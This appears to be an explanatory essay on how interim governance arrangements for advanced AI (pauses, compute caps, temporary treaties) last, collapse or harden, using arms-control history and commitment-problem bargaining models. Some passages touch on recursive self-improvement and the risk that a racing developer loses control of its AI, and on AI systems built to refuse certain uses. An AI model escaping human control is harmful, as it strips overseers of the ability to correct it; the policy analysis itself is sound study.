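# What makes interim governance arrangements for advanced AI last, collapse or harden

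## What an interim arrangement is and how it can end

In November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company wants the time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well an AI system's behavior matches what people intend), and it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

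An interim arrangement is a set of rules, or an institution, that its makers declare temporary and expect to replace, relax or end. Anthropic's delay is a small example with a single party. Larger ones include the missile limits that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted for five years in 1972, and the interim constitutions that some countries use after a civil war while their politicians negotiate a final one. For advanced AI, people have proposed or adopted pauses, limits on computing power, voluntary commitments, and treaties that leave the hardest questions for a later treaty. The definitive settlement is the lasting arrangement that the makers expect to come next, such as that later treaty. AI can change a good deal before a temporary rule's replacement is ready. Some temporary rules will keep working through such a change, while others will fail or become permanent without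 anyone choosing that.

### The marks of an interim arrangement

An arrangement counts as interim here if its makers declared it temporary, stated what it was for, and expected a particular successor or end.

The 1972 Interim Agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which limited missiles, meets the whole definition. It was to last five years "unless replaced earlier by an agreement on more complete measures", according to the text reproduced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). In the same article, the two governments made it their objective to conclude that replacement as soon as possible.

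Declaring the limits temporary made them easier to accept. They were slightly higher for the Soviet Union, which already had missiles under construction, while the United States had the advantage in long-range bombers and forward bases. Neither side much liked this, so they agreed to it for only five years. The US Senate still attached a demand for roughly equal limits in all future agreements. Another article provided that the interim obligations would not prejudice the terms of later agreements, so neither side gave away its negotiating position by signing.

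A stated purpose also matters, because without one nobody can tell later whether the arrangement has done its job. "Buying time" is too vague without specifying what the time is for, such as negotiating a treaty, finishing a piece of research or setting up an inspectorate. An outsider can check whether those things have been done.

The expected successor may be a document. Zulueta-Fülscher (2015), in *Interim Constitutions*, defines an interim constitution as a founding legal document that claims supreme authority for a certain period, until a planned final constitution replaces it. Zulueta-Fülscher adds that no constitution is ever final, and that the word means only that nobody expects a successor. Likewise, a "definitive settlement" can change, but its makers do not expect it to be replaced.

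Sometimes the makers of an interim arrangement expect it to end without a successor. They can fix an end date, known as a sunset clause, or they can set a test. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, calls a test for loosening the restrictions a relaxation condition, and treats a test for ending the agreement as a special case. Finke reviewed eight international agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their drafters mostly wrote rules for a state that wants to leave early.

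### Four things it is easily confused with

A permanent rule with a review clause also allows for change, but its makers expect it to stay. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the same two governments signed on the same day as the SALT I Interim Agreement, had unlimited duration, with a joint review every five years. It would continue even if a review produced nothing, whereas the interim limits would expire if the talks on offensive missiles produced nothing.

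An emergency measure starts with an event and should end with a return to the ordinary rules. Chatham House, the London policy institute, recommends that governments prepare emergency powers for an AI crisis. These would take effect automatically under pre-defined conditions and allow temporary restrictions on the operation of AI systems. An interim arrangement leads instead to rules that are still unfinished.

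In a pilot scheme, a government tests a rule on a small scale to learn whether it works well enough to make permanent, so even a failed pilot is useful. When an interim arrangement fails, however, the activity usually goes unrestrained until the replacement comes.

A soft-law pledge is a promise without legal force. In September 2026 six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of its terms as "police yourselves". A pledge can be both soft and interim, because "soft" describes how strongly it binds and "interim" describes how long it should run. The accord is a borderline case of an interim arrangement because the White House was only considering whether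 to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), which is weaker than expecting a successor.

Much of the interim governance of AI is also soft law. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and includes the leading laboratories' voluntary commitments because they are the governance that actually operates for the most capable systems. When such an arrangement fails, it can be hard to tell whether it failed because it was temporary or because it was not binding.

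### Four endings

In a **planned handover**, the successor takes over, or the makers end the arrangement because it has served its purpose. This is fairly common. Zulueta-Fülscher counts 30 interim constitutions adopted between 1990 and 2015, of which 18 contributed to a process that produced a final constitution. South Africa's lasted three years, from 1994 to 1997, and Poland's "Small Constitution" lasted five.

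**Repeated renewal** happens when the successor is late and the parties extend the interim arrangement or replace it with another. Somalia adopted a transitional charter in 2004 and a provisional constitution in 2012. Burundi also went through two interim constitutions before its final one. Late successors are normal in arms control too. American and Soviet leaders agreed on equal ceilings of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers at Vladivostok in 1974, but talks on a treaty to replace the SALT I Interim Agreement stayed deadlocked for another five years, according to the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*. The interim agreement's term ended in 1977, while the talks were still deadlocked.

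**Collapse** means that the arrangement stops constraining anyone before its purpose is met, though its legal text may remain formally valid. In 1993, Rwanda's government and rebels signed the Arusha Accords, a peace agreement that also served as an interim constitution. The genocide began shortly afterwards, yet Zulueta-Fülscher lists the accords as valid until 2003. Judged by those dates alone, the accords would appear to have lasted ten years.

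**Hardening** occurs when a temporary arrangement becomes permanent, or shifts to a new purpose, without anyone having decided that it should. Hungary's 1989 interim constitution became permanent after an attempt to draft its replacement failed. Parts of an arrangement can harden even when the whole does not. Zulueta-Fülscher finds that interim provisions are more likely than not to survive into the permanent framework, and calls them "sticky".

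Renewal and hardening can look alike from outside. Nine of the 30 interim constitutions were still in force in 2015. Most of those nine were less than five years old, and their successors may just have been delayed, but Eritrea's dated from 1992 and is harder to describe as transitional. Renewal differs from hardening in that somebody still makes a real choice when the term runs out. A parliament renews a law when it weighs the alternatives before extending it for another year, but if it extends the law every year because nobody has prepared anything else, the arrangement is close to hardening.

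### Why durability is not the same as long life

Here, durability means an interim arrangement's capacity to keep doing its job until someone deliberately replaces or ends it. An arrangement can survive without being durable in this sense if it continues to exist after it stops doing its job.

Suppose that several governments agree on a two-year compute cap, an upper limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. They want to give a new institute time to develop tests for dangerous capabilities, which they intend to use to license large models. In one version, every developer respects the cap, the institute finishes after 20 months, and licensing replaces the cap on the last day of the second year. The cap was fully durable even though it ended after two years, because it lasted as long as the governments intended.

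In another version the institute gets nowhere and the governments keep extending the cap. Developers find better training methods, so each year they need only a third as much computing power as the year before for the same result. After two years, a training run at the cap achieves what would have taken 9 times the cap at the start. After five years the factor is 3⁵, or 243. The cap is still law and everyone still obeys it, but it no longer holds back the models it was meant to hold back. It is therefore much less durable than the other cap, even though it lasted more than twice as long. It may well also hinder a university that wants to train a large, harmless model with old methods.

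Ending on time does not show that an arrangement succeeded, either. If the cap had lapsed after exactly two years with no tests ready, that would still have been a collapse.

The rate of improvement in this example is made up, but the mechanism is real. Finke assumes this kind of cap and notes that it would not pause AI development, because better training data and algorithms would keep producing more capable models under the cap.

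### The AI background

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) gives a common definition that also includes danger, describing a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose a severe risk to public safety. Under either definition, the models that count as frontier change over time, so a rule that identifies today's frontier models by a fixed numerical threshold will later cover ordinary ones.

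Developers train such a model by running enormous amounts of data through a program that gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. The long first stage is called pretraining. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used in training, and regulators care about it because it is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that over a decade of evidence now supports "scaling laws", regularities that link more computing power to more general ability. Compute is also more practical to regulate, because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to see.

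Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Part of this is already routine. Amodei reports that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attribute much of the increase to help from AI, ABC News reports. Anthropic has since introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement among its proposed principles for legislation. This acceleration is a problem for temporary rules,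 because the amount of AI progress that happens in two years may be growing.

The main American AI companies are roughly those at the White House meeting on the September accord: Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which develop models, and Nvidia, which designs chips. China is the other leading country. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Amodei estimates that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. With such small gaps, a company or country that holds back alone for half a year may lose its lead. Because the United States and China lead the field, Washington and Beijing matter most to any international limit. The European Union has a comprehensive AI law, the AI Act, and Britain runs a government institute that tests frontier models before release.

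Rulemaking is usually slower than any of this. Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act, and grants that there are often good reasons for this, since governments hold grave powers and should not use them hastily. Laws were also hard to design before AI's larger effects had appeared, because nobody knew quite what they should address. International bodies tend to be slower still. Chatham House expects open multilateral talks to be of little use in the middle of an AI emergency and wants governments to draft agreements beforehand. It cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a family of refrigerant gases. American officials had a full draft ready years before enough governments were willing to adopt it.

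A capability jump is a gain in what AI systems can do that is large and fast compared with the time needed to revise the rules. A company that can rewrite its safety policy in a fortnight may be able to handle an advance that takes six months, but the same advance is a jump for a treaty that needs two years and a ratification vote to change.

### What historical comparison can show

AI has few temporary rules, and they are recent, so most of the evidence has to come from elsewhere. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* lists historical case studies among the field's regular methods. Hatz found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history alone.

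There are few cases, and nobody can rerun them. No one knows how many missiles the superpowers would have built after 1972 without the interim limits. Rost has the same problem with AI cases. Governance looked weaker where the AI systems were more capable, but the cases with the most capable systems also had the weakest institutions, and six cases are too few to separate the two explanations. Rost presents the result as a pattern to test and does not claim that more capable systems caused the weaker governance.

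Researchers also tend to pick famous cases, and fewer historians study temporary agreements that lapsed quietly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives three reasons for relying on nuclear precedents: the stakes are comparable, the record of rivals building trust is the most extensive, and AI researchers already share some intuitions about deterrence. Only the first reason concerns a similarity between the technologies, while the other two concern how well documented the cases are and how receptive the audience is.

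A full count helps, but it depends on who decides what to include. Zulueta-Fülscher leaves Hungary out of the 30 interim constitutions because its interim text became permanent. That is reasonable for a study of transitions, but it omits one of the clearest cases of hardening, so anyone who uses the total to estimate how often hardening happens will get too low a figure.

Governments signed the arms treaties and controlled the weapons, whereas private companies build frontier models. This makes some things harder, since a treaty between states binds a company only through its government. But it makes others easier, since a government can fine a company or send in inspectors, which no one could do to the Soviet Union.

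Speed is probably the most serious difference. Finke contrasts AI with the thinning of the ozone layer, which was slow and roughly linear, so governments could sign a convention in 1985 that committed them to research but imposed no binding cuts, and work out the restrictions later. For AI, Finke would have governments impose restrictions from the first day and research when to relax them. Hatz suspects that even the choice of analogy may go out of date faster than scholars can study it.

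Hatz still defends the comparison, arguing that much of its use does not depend on close similarity. Failures, for example, are instructive. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it, on one reading because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The lesson is that rivals will not accept a deal that locks in someone else's lead. It rests on how governments bargain, and faster technology gives no reason to think that has changed. Lessons about timing apply much less well to AI. Five years was a workable term for missile limits in 1972, but that helps very little in choosing a term for a compute cap.

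## Why sudden capability gains break temporary bargains

Two rivals can both prefer a deal to a fight, understand each other completely, and still be unable to make the deal last. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains how this can lead to war, and most of the explanation applies to any temporary arrangement between parties whose relative strength is changing.

### The commitment problem

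Fearon argued that because war harms both sides, there should almost always be a division of the disputed goods that both prefer to fighting. If one country would win three times out of four, its neighbor could give up about three-quarters of what they are disputing, and both would avoid the damage of war. Rational governments might still miss such a deal because each has private information about its own strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it. Or they might face a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a party that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise to keep its terms.

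Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with 1914. German and Austrian leaders watched Russia's army grow and expected a stronger Russia to push harder in the Balkans, which could have destabilized Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in return for peace, but there was no point in offering. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a more aggressive Russian policy, so Russia would have pursued one. Fearon thinks this made Berlin much more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

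On this account, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, rather than a later attack. It can't rely on the rival's promise to keep the current deal, even if neither government is greedy or deceitful and each knows the other's motives, because the rival will have a reason to reopen the deal once it is stronger, whatever it intends now.

Interim arrangements are especially exposed to sudden capability gains because their parties have already agreed to bargain again. Whoever is ahead when talks on the final settlement begin will probably get the better terms. The SALT I clause on later agreements could not protect either side from a change in relative strength.

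### Powell's condition

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) turned the argument into a general condition. In the model, two sides divide a flow of benefits each period and cannot commit to future divisions. At any time, either side can take a drastic step that locks in an expected share of all future benefits but destroys some of them. Powell's examples include wars, coups, and officials insulating a policy so that their political opponents cannot undo it. For AI, the drastic step is breakout, which means leaving or secretly breaking an arrangement to gain a decisive lead.

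Call the side that is about to gain strength side 1 and the other side 2. Let M₂(t) be what side 2 can secure by breaking out today, and M₁(t+1) what side 1 will be able to secure by breaking out next period. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a benefit next period is worth compared with the same benefit now. If one unit of benefit arrives each period, the whole flow is worth B = 1/(1 − δ). No peaceful deal exists if

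M₂(t) + δM₁(t+1) > B

The deal fails if the declining side's breakout value today plus the rising side's discounted breakout value tomorrow exceeds the total to be shared.

Side 2 will break out unless side 1 offers it at least M₂(t). Today side 1 can hand over at most the whole current benefit, which is 1. For the future it can credibly promise only B − M₁(t+1), because once it is strong it will never settle for less than it could take. Its best credible offer is therefore 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]. Since 1 + δB = B, this offer is less than M₂(t) exactly when the inequality holds.

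Powell also states the condition in terms of the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together save by not breaking out. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within one period is larger than this surplus.

### A worked example

Suppose the benefit is 1 per period and the discount factor is 0.9, so the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Breakout destroys 20% of it, so a side that wins with probability p gets 8p on average. Both sides start with a 0.5 chance of winning, so each can expect 4 from breakout.

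Now one side's chance is about to jump to 0.9 in a single period. From then on, that side can secure 7.2, which leaves 2.8 for the other. The most the rising side can offer today is 1 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 3.52, but the other side can get 4 by breaking out at once, so the deal fails. A permanent equal split would have given each side 5, but the rising side cannot credibly promise it.

Suppose instead that the rise takes two periods, first to 0.7 and then to 0.9. In the middle period the rising side can offer 3.52, for the same reason as before, which exceeds the 2.4 the other side could then secure by breaking out. At the start, the rising side can therefore offer up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.52 = 4.17. This is more than the 4 the other side could secure by breaking out immediately, so the deal holds.

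The speed of a shift can matter as much as its size. The total shift is the same in both versions, but the slower one gives the rising side an extra period to make concessions before it grows too strong for anyone to rely on its promises.

Even a slow rise can break a deal. If the two-period rise ends at 0.95, the best offer falls to 3.84 and the deal fails, even though neither step alone is large enough to meet Powell's condition. Krainin (2015) shows more generally that relatively slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. With these numbers, adding a third period is enough to save the deal.

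| Rising side's winning chance, period by period | Most it can offer at the start | What the other side gets by breaking out | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.9 | 3.52 | 4 | fails |
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 4.17 | 4 | holds |
| 0.5, 0.725, 0.95 | 3.84 | 4 | fails |
| 0.5, 0.65, 0.8, 0.95 | 4.46 | 4 | holds |

The numbers are made up, but two design lessons seem to follow from the example. Spreading a capability jump over a longer period helps a bargain hold, even if AI ends up just as capable, which is one argument for the proposed legal speed limit on self-improvement. The side that expects to fall behind should also get its compensation early. In the deals that hold, it receives the entire benefit for as long as the shift lasts. A promise to compensate it in the definitive settlement is worth much less, because the other side will be stronger by then.

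### How well AI fits the theory

The example assumes that a gain in capability brings a gain in power. For AI this is controversial, and Fearon is one of the doubters. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2025 essay in which Fearon discusses the fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could neutralize a nuclear deterrent by finding submarines or building a leak-proof missile shield. Fearon answers that countermeasures could defeat such attempts, and that brilliant ideas must still get through procurement and production. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) are unsure that a "decisive strategic advantage" is possible, meaning the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. It would require making retaliation bearable, which is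 very hard against a nuclear state. By contrast, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to AI, puts the chance that a country which develops superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage at more than half.

The disagreement matters because, in the theory, the commitment problem breaks a deal only if the shift in power is large. In the worked example, a deal can survive any single-period jump that leaves the leader's chance of winning at or below about 0.83. If the other side's submarines keep the leader's chance below that, the commitment problem alone will not break the deal.

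But governments act on the shift in power they expect, and they may overestimate it. Patell and Guest worry most that a rival might take extreme preventive action because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that American AI threatens its survival. The kind of shift may matter too. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* contrasts the fast but gradual growth of Japan and Germany in the 1980s, which the United States never treated as a security threat, with a possible Iranian decision to build nuclear weapons. That decision would transform the relationship between the United States and Iran. AI could resemble the growth if it spreads through an economy over many years. A government's decision to let AI systems improve their successors at full speed would be more like the decision to build nuclear weapons, but it is also a specific act that an interim arrangement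 could forbid.

#### Whether rivals can see who is ahead

Powell's condition assumes that both sides know each other's present and future strength, but with AI they often will not. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellite pictures give a fair idea of how much computing power a country has, but not of what the country is running or how capable its models are. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that even experts' measurements are imprecise.

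Poor visibility adds the other cause of war, private information, to the commitment problem. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan knew much more about both armies, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it said so, and explaining its plans would have spoiled them. Similarly, an AI developer with a powerful unreleased model could prove its lead by revealing how the model works, but might lose the lead by doing so.

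More openness would probably help on balance, but a government that learns how far behind it is may become more willing to break out. And in Powell's model, bargaining breaks down even though both sides have complete information.

#### Whether a short lead is dangerous

America's lead over China may look harmless because it is short, and Patell and Guest find some comfort in that. Rivals who expect to catch up need to trust American restraint only until they do.

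With the same numbers as before, a temporary lead creates the opposite danger. Suppose one side's chance rises to 0.9 for one period, then falls back to 0.5 as the other side catches up. While it is ahead, it can secure 7.2. The other side will soon be able to secure 4 again, so it can credibly offer the leader at most 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. The leader therefore does better by breaking out while it can. Foreseeing this, the other side has even more reason to break out first, because waiting would bring it at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.72, compared with 4 now.

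A sudden capability gain threatens a temporary bargain only if the leader can turn a short lead into a lasting advantage. A six-month lead is not much use if new weapons take five years to build, but it could be decisive if AI speeds up AI research, so that a small lead compounds into a large one. Rendall and colleagues treat both scenarios as possible, and nobody can yet rule out either. A drafter who is unsure should probably worry more about the second, because the lead would either become decisive or disappear before the parties could amend a treaty.

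#### Whether the gains can be shared

In Powell's model the parties can divide the benefits however they like. Some benefits of AI, such as new medicines or cheaper energy, can be divided this way. Security is harder to divide, but Powell argues that the obstacle to agreement is enforcement rather than indivisibility. Two sides fighting over something that cannot be split could avoid the losses of war by drawing lots with the same odds, but they have no way to make the loser of the draw comply.

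AI may also make the total much larger. This makes a rival less likely to break out if it can only destroy the leader's program, but may make it more likely to do so if it has a chance of winning the race. Suppose that the rising side's AI doubles the benefit from the next period on. The rising side can then offer the other side up to 6.04 today. If the other side could break out only by destroying the technology, it would get 4, as before, and the deal would hold. If it had an even chance of capturing the technology or developing it first, breakout would be worth 7.6 to it, and the deal would fail.

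#### Whether companies behave like states

Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shootout, but each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. They need a sheriff to keep the peace. Governments have no sheriff above them, but companies in the same country have their government. If five American developers agree to hold back, a law can bind them all to the promise so that none can simply walk away. A purely voluntary pledge would leave them in the same position as the gunslingers.

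A government that enforces a bargain can later stop enforcing it. Powell lists the fact that one Congress cannot bind another among the reasons bargainers cannot commit. American law also cannot bind a Chinese developer.

Patell and Guest think that, in dealings between countries, the difference between companies and states is smaller than it seems. Governments can buy what companies build. For example, the US military has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards with a ceiling of $200 million. Foreign governments may also assume that companies have close ties to their own governments when they have few. Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as a sign of American state power.

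Powell shows that the faction in power may choose a war that is bad for the country if winning would help it stay in office. The faction accepts a smaller total benefit for the country in return for a larger share of it. By the same reasoning, a company's managers might break an arrangement that is good for the company as a whole if they expect to lose investors, staff or their own jobs by holding back.

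### What could make a deal hold

#### Side payments

If the rising side's later promises are not credible, it can put something at stake now. Patell and Guest discuss escrow, in which a country hands over assets and gets them back only if it complies. In the worked example, the side that jumps to 0.9 could secure 7.2 by abandoning an equal split that gives it 5, a gain of 2.2. A deposit worth more than 2.2, forfeited on breakout, would make the equal split credible. The deposit would exceed two periods of benefits, and somebody beyond the leader's reach would have to hold it.

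For AI, the deposit would also have to keep its value. Patell and Guest note that if AI makes a country enormously richer, sums that look huge today may later look trivial. Ordinary gestures of good faith are even weaker. A government could spend heavily now to show that its intentions are peaceful, but an aggressive government would be willing to spend just as much, because it has even more to gain from keeping its rivals quiet until it is strong. Reputation helps a little, but voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries may be unable to punish a country that has outgrown them.

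Intentions can also change. A president who sincerely promises restraint may find the promise less attractive once dominance is possible, or may have a successor who does not feel bound by it. Patell and Guest conclude that in the hardest case, where everyone is certain that the United States alone will gain overwhelming power, credible restraint would take both a great deal of policy effort and technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about realistic cases, where a rival is unsure whether such power is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether it would misuse it. Such a rival needs much less reassurance to refrain from war.

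#### Shared control

A rising state can also keep the shift in power too small to break the deal by limiting or giving away some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon reads the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let the others gain too, which reduced their incentive to start a preventive war. For AI, the equivalent might be joint access to chips or models, or hardware that blocks certain uses.

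Handing over a source of power can create a commitment problem, because the recipient may use it to demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defense of Leningrad, partly because the Finns did not trust him to stop there, and the Winter War followed. Powell, building on Fearon's later work, finds that such concessions are safe when each one changes the balance only a little. If fighting destroys 20% of the benefits, as in the example, a single concession would have to raise the recipient's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to ensure a war. This favors transferring chips or access in small installments.

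A more ambitious idea is to build AI systems that cannot or will not help one country overpower another. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee and list its difficulties. Nobody can yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Rivals would need a way to verify that no secret system exists. An AI that refuses to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people use in weapons. And each system would have to pass the same refusal on to the systems it helps create, which would make mistakes in its goals harder to correct.

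#### Mutual vulnerability

If each side can still badly hurt the other after a jump in capability, breakout is worth less. Nuclear weapons already provide some of this deterrence. One proposal is for countries to also threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that gets too far ahead. This has some support in Fearon's model, where the declining side's bargaining power would not fall if it could commit to fighting later instead of giving in.

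Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that such a standoff would be stable. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI. Rivals must be able to see and damage each other's projects, so security must be tight enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but loose enough for foreign governments to get in. Training that needs many thousands of advanced chips is easy to find and hit, but this could change. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over activity that looks harmless, although they think an attack would be more likely if runaway recursive self-improvement were visibly under way.

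Constant readiness is expensive too. In a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wrote that the country might then have to consider starting the war itself at the best moment. It never did, but the letter suggests that an interim arrangement based on threats should also be cheap enough to keep up.

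#### A loss that both sides would share

The biggest difference between AI and earlier weapons is that the winner of a race might lose control of what it has built. If breakout in the worked example also carries a 5% chance of destroying everything for both sides, a side with winning chance p gets 7.6p instead of 8p. The declining side can then secure 3.8, slightly less than the 3.84 the rising side can offer, so the deal that failed after a one-period jump now just holds.

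A fairly small shared risk can therefore do much to deter breakout, provided that both sides believe in the risk and that breakout triggers it. If the agreed path is just as dangerous, the risk no longer deters breakout. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) goes further. It argues that if building superintelligence has a non-negligible chance of causing a war, a loss of control or upheaval in a state's internal politics, the United States and China would both prefer that nobody built it, even if neither cared about humanity as a whole.

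*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states may race even when they would all be better off not racing. If coming first is worth −1 to a country and coming second is worth −5, it will race whenever it expects its rival to, although both would get zero if neither raced. The paper also argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work, because they don't change these payoffs.

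But with those numbers, a country that was confident of its rival's restraint would hold back too. Fearon thinks it far-fetched that a small number of states would fail to cooperate in such a situation if coordination were the only problem. Cooperation gets much harder if either government thinks coming first is worth more than zero. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They compare this to the way governments treat nuclear deterrence as if it will never fail because it has not failed yet. Evidence about loss of control that convinced both governments could therefore strengthen an interim arrangement more than another signature would.

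### Agreeing before or after a crisis

Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that international agreements made well before a jump in capabilities tend to fail, even though making a deal early seems sensible if a jump can break it. The Washington Naval Treaty came in 1922, four years after the First World War. There had been good arguments for ending the naval race throughout, but the treaty became possible only when the British could no longer afford to race and the Americans had little need for more ships.

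Leicht sees no such alignment for AI. The United States can regulate its own companies, wants little from other countries on AI, and would distrust anything China led. Other countries have little leverage, and many underrate the technology. When Washington sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips, governments that understood the stakes would have fought over their place, but Leicht saw remarkably little fighting.

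Leicht also argues that governments will change their minds about AI several times during any long negotiation, and that each time they will reopen what they had settled. The European Union's AI Act began as technical consumer-market legislation. Then AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over from specialist advisers, and the act nearly failed. Leicht therefore expects useful agreements, like the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear program, to be narrow and reactive and to come out of crises. He concedes that the Iran deal did not last, and that the Treaty of Versailles shows how badly a settlement made in a heated moment can turn out.

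Chatham House draws nearly the opposite lesson from past crises. Crises mostly activate existing mechanisms and seldom create new ones, so what governments can do in a crisis depends on what they prepared beforehand. Chatham House wants governments to settle the core of an agreement early, including its main obligations, its language and the outline of its enforcement. Separate modules would let them adapt the agreement to the crisis that occurs. They could leave the most contentious questions, such as who bears the burden and how much sovereignty to give up, until the agreement enters into force.

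Leicht and Chatham House both want proposals prepared in advance. Leicht wants them "in the drawer", short and simple enough to use at a late-night summit, and notes that many temporary treaties have prepared the way for broader institutions. They disagree about whether governments will draft the proposals together. Chatham House's approach depends on states agreeing on key obligations in advance, and Leicht's central argument is that they won't. Experts can write drafts without governments, but those drafts save less time because governments still have to negotiate them.

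Waiting for a crisis has another weakness, which follows from the commitment problem. Leicht's examples of crises are misuse, the spread of dangerous systems to rogue actors, a ruinously expensive race and mass migration, all of which would bring incentives together because they would hurt the leading countries too. A capability jump by one side would drive incentives apart. While nobody is sure who will be ahead, each side has some reason to insure itself against ending up behind, but the leader loses that reason once the jump happens.

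Signing an agreement early does not solve this, because a leader that has pulled far enough ahead can ignore it. Equipment and staff might survive if they are already in place and the leader cannot easily remove them. Barnett and Scher propose something of this kind, which they call an Off Switch. It consists of the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI development, built before anyone has decided to use them. Governments that disagree about whether AI is dangerous could still agree to build it, because building it does not commit them to a halt. But it would require monitoring chips and data centers, and Leicht thinks the great powers will be reluctant to allow any outside access now that they are guarding their best models more closely.

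## Expiry dates, renewals and what happens if nobody agrees

The simplest way to make an arrangement temporary is to give it an end date. The date makes the arrangement easier to sign, since a party that misjudges the deal is stuck with it for only a few years. It also forces the parties to decide again. Everyone knows years ahead when that decision will come, so they can bargain, lobby or prepare with the date in mind.

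### The price of a short commitment

Gersen (2007) explains in *Temporary Legislation* that a law that lapses gives its beneficiaries only the first few years of the discounted benefits that a permanent one would bring. The same arithmetic applies to burdens. With the discount factor of 0.9 from the earlier example, a restriction that costs a developer 1 a year costs it 10 in total if permanent, but only 4.1 if it ends after five years.

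The saving depends on the restriction actually ending. If the developer expects a 50% chance of renewal every five years, the cost rises to 5.8. At a 90% chance, the cost is 8.7, and the end date makes the restriction only slightly easier to accept. An end date can therefore get both sides to sign, supporters because they expect renewal and opponents because they expect the restriction to lapse, but one side will be disappointed when the date arrives.

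### Why states choose agreements that end

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that a permanent commitment is often less credible than a temporary one, because a state that ends up losing from it will break it. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) describes states that know cooperation will bring gains but not how those gains will be divided. They sign for a limited period, learn from experience who is gaining, and then renegotiate.

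The more results vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, the less the parties can learn from a few years of experience. This could be a serious problem for AI. A year without an AI disaster may mean that a compute cap is working, or that nothing would have happened anyway.

*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) predicted that states would use finite terms more when they are more uncertain and more averse to risk, and less when finite terms are burdensome. The predictions held up well in a random sample of agreements. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) describes a later, larger version of the dataset, with 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, concluded between 1925 and 2004, on economics, the environment, human rights and security. One group of coders judged what problems the states had faced, and a separate group recorded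 each agreement's design. About 60% of the agreements involved high uncertainty about how cooperation would turn out. Most had an end date, including over 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones, according to Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law*.

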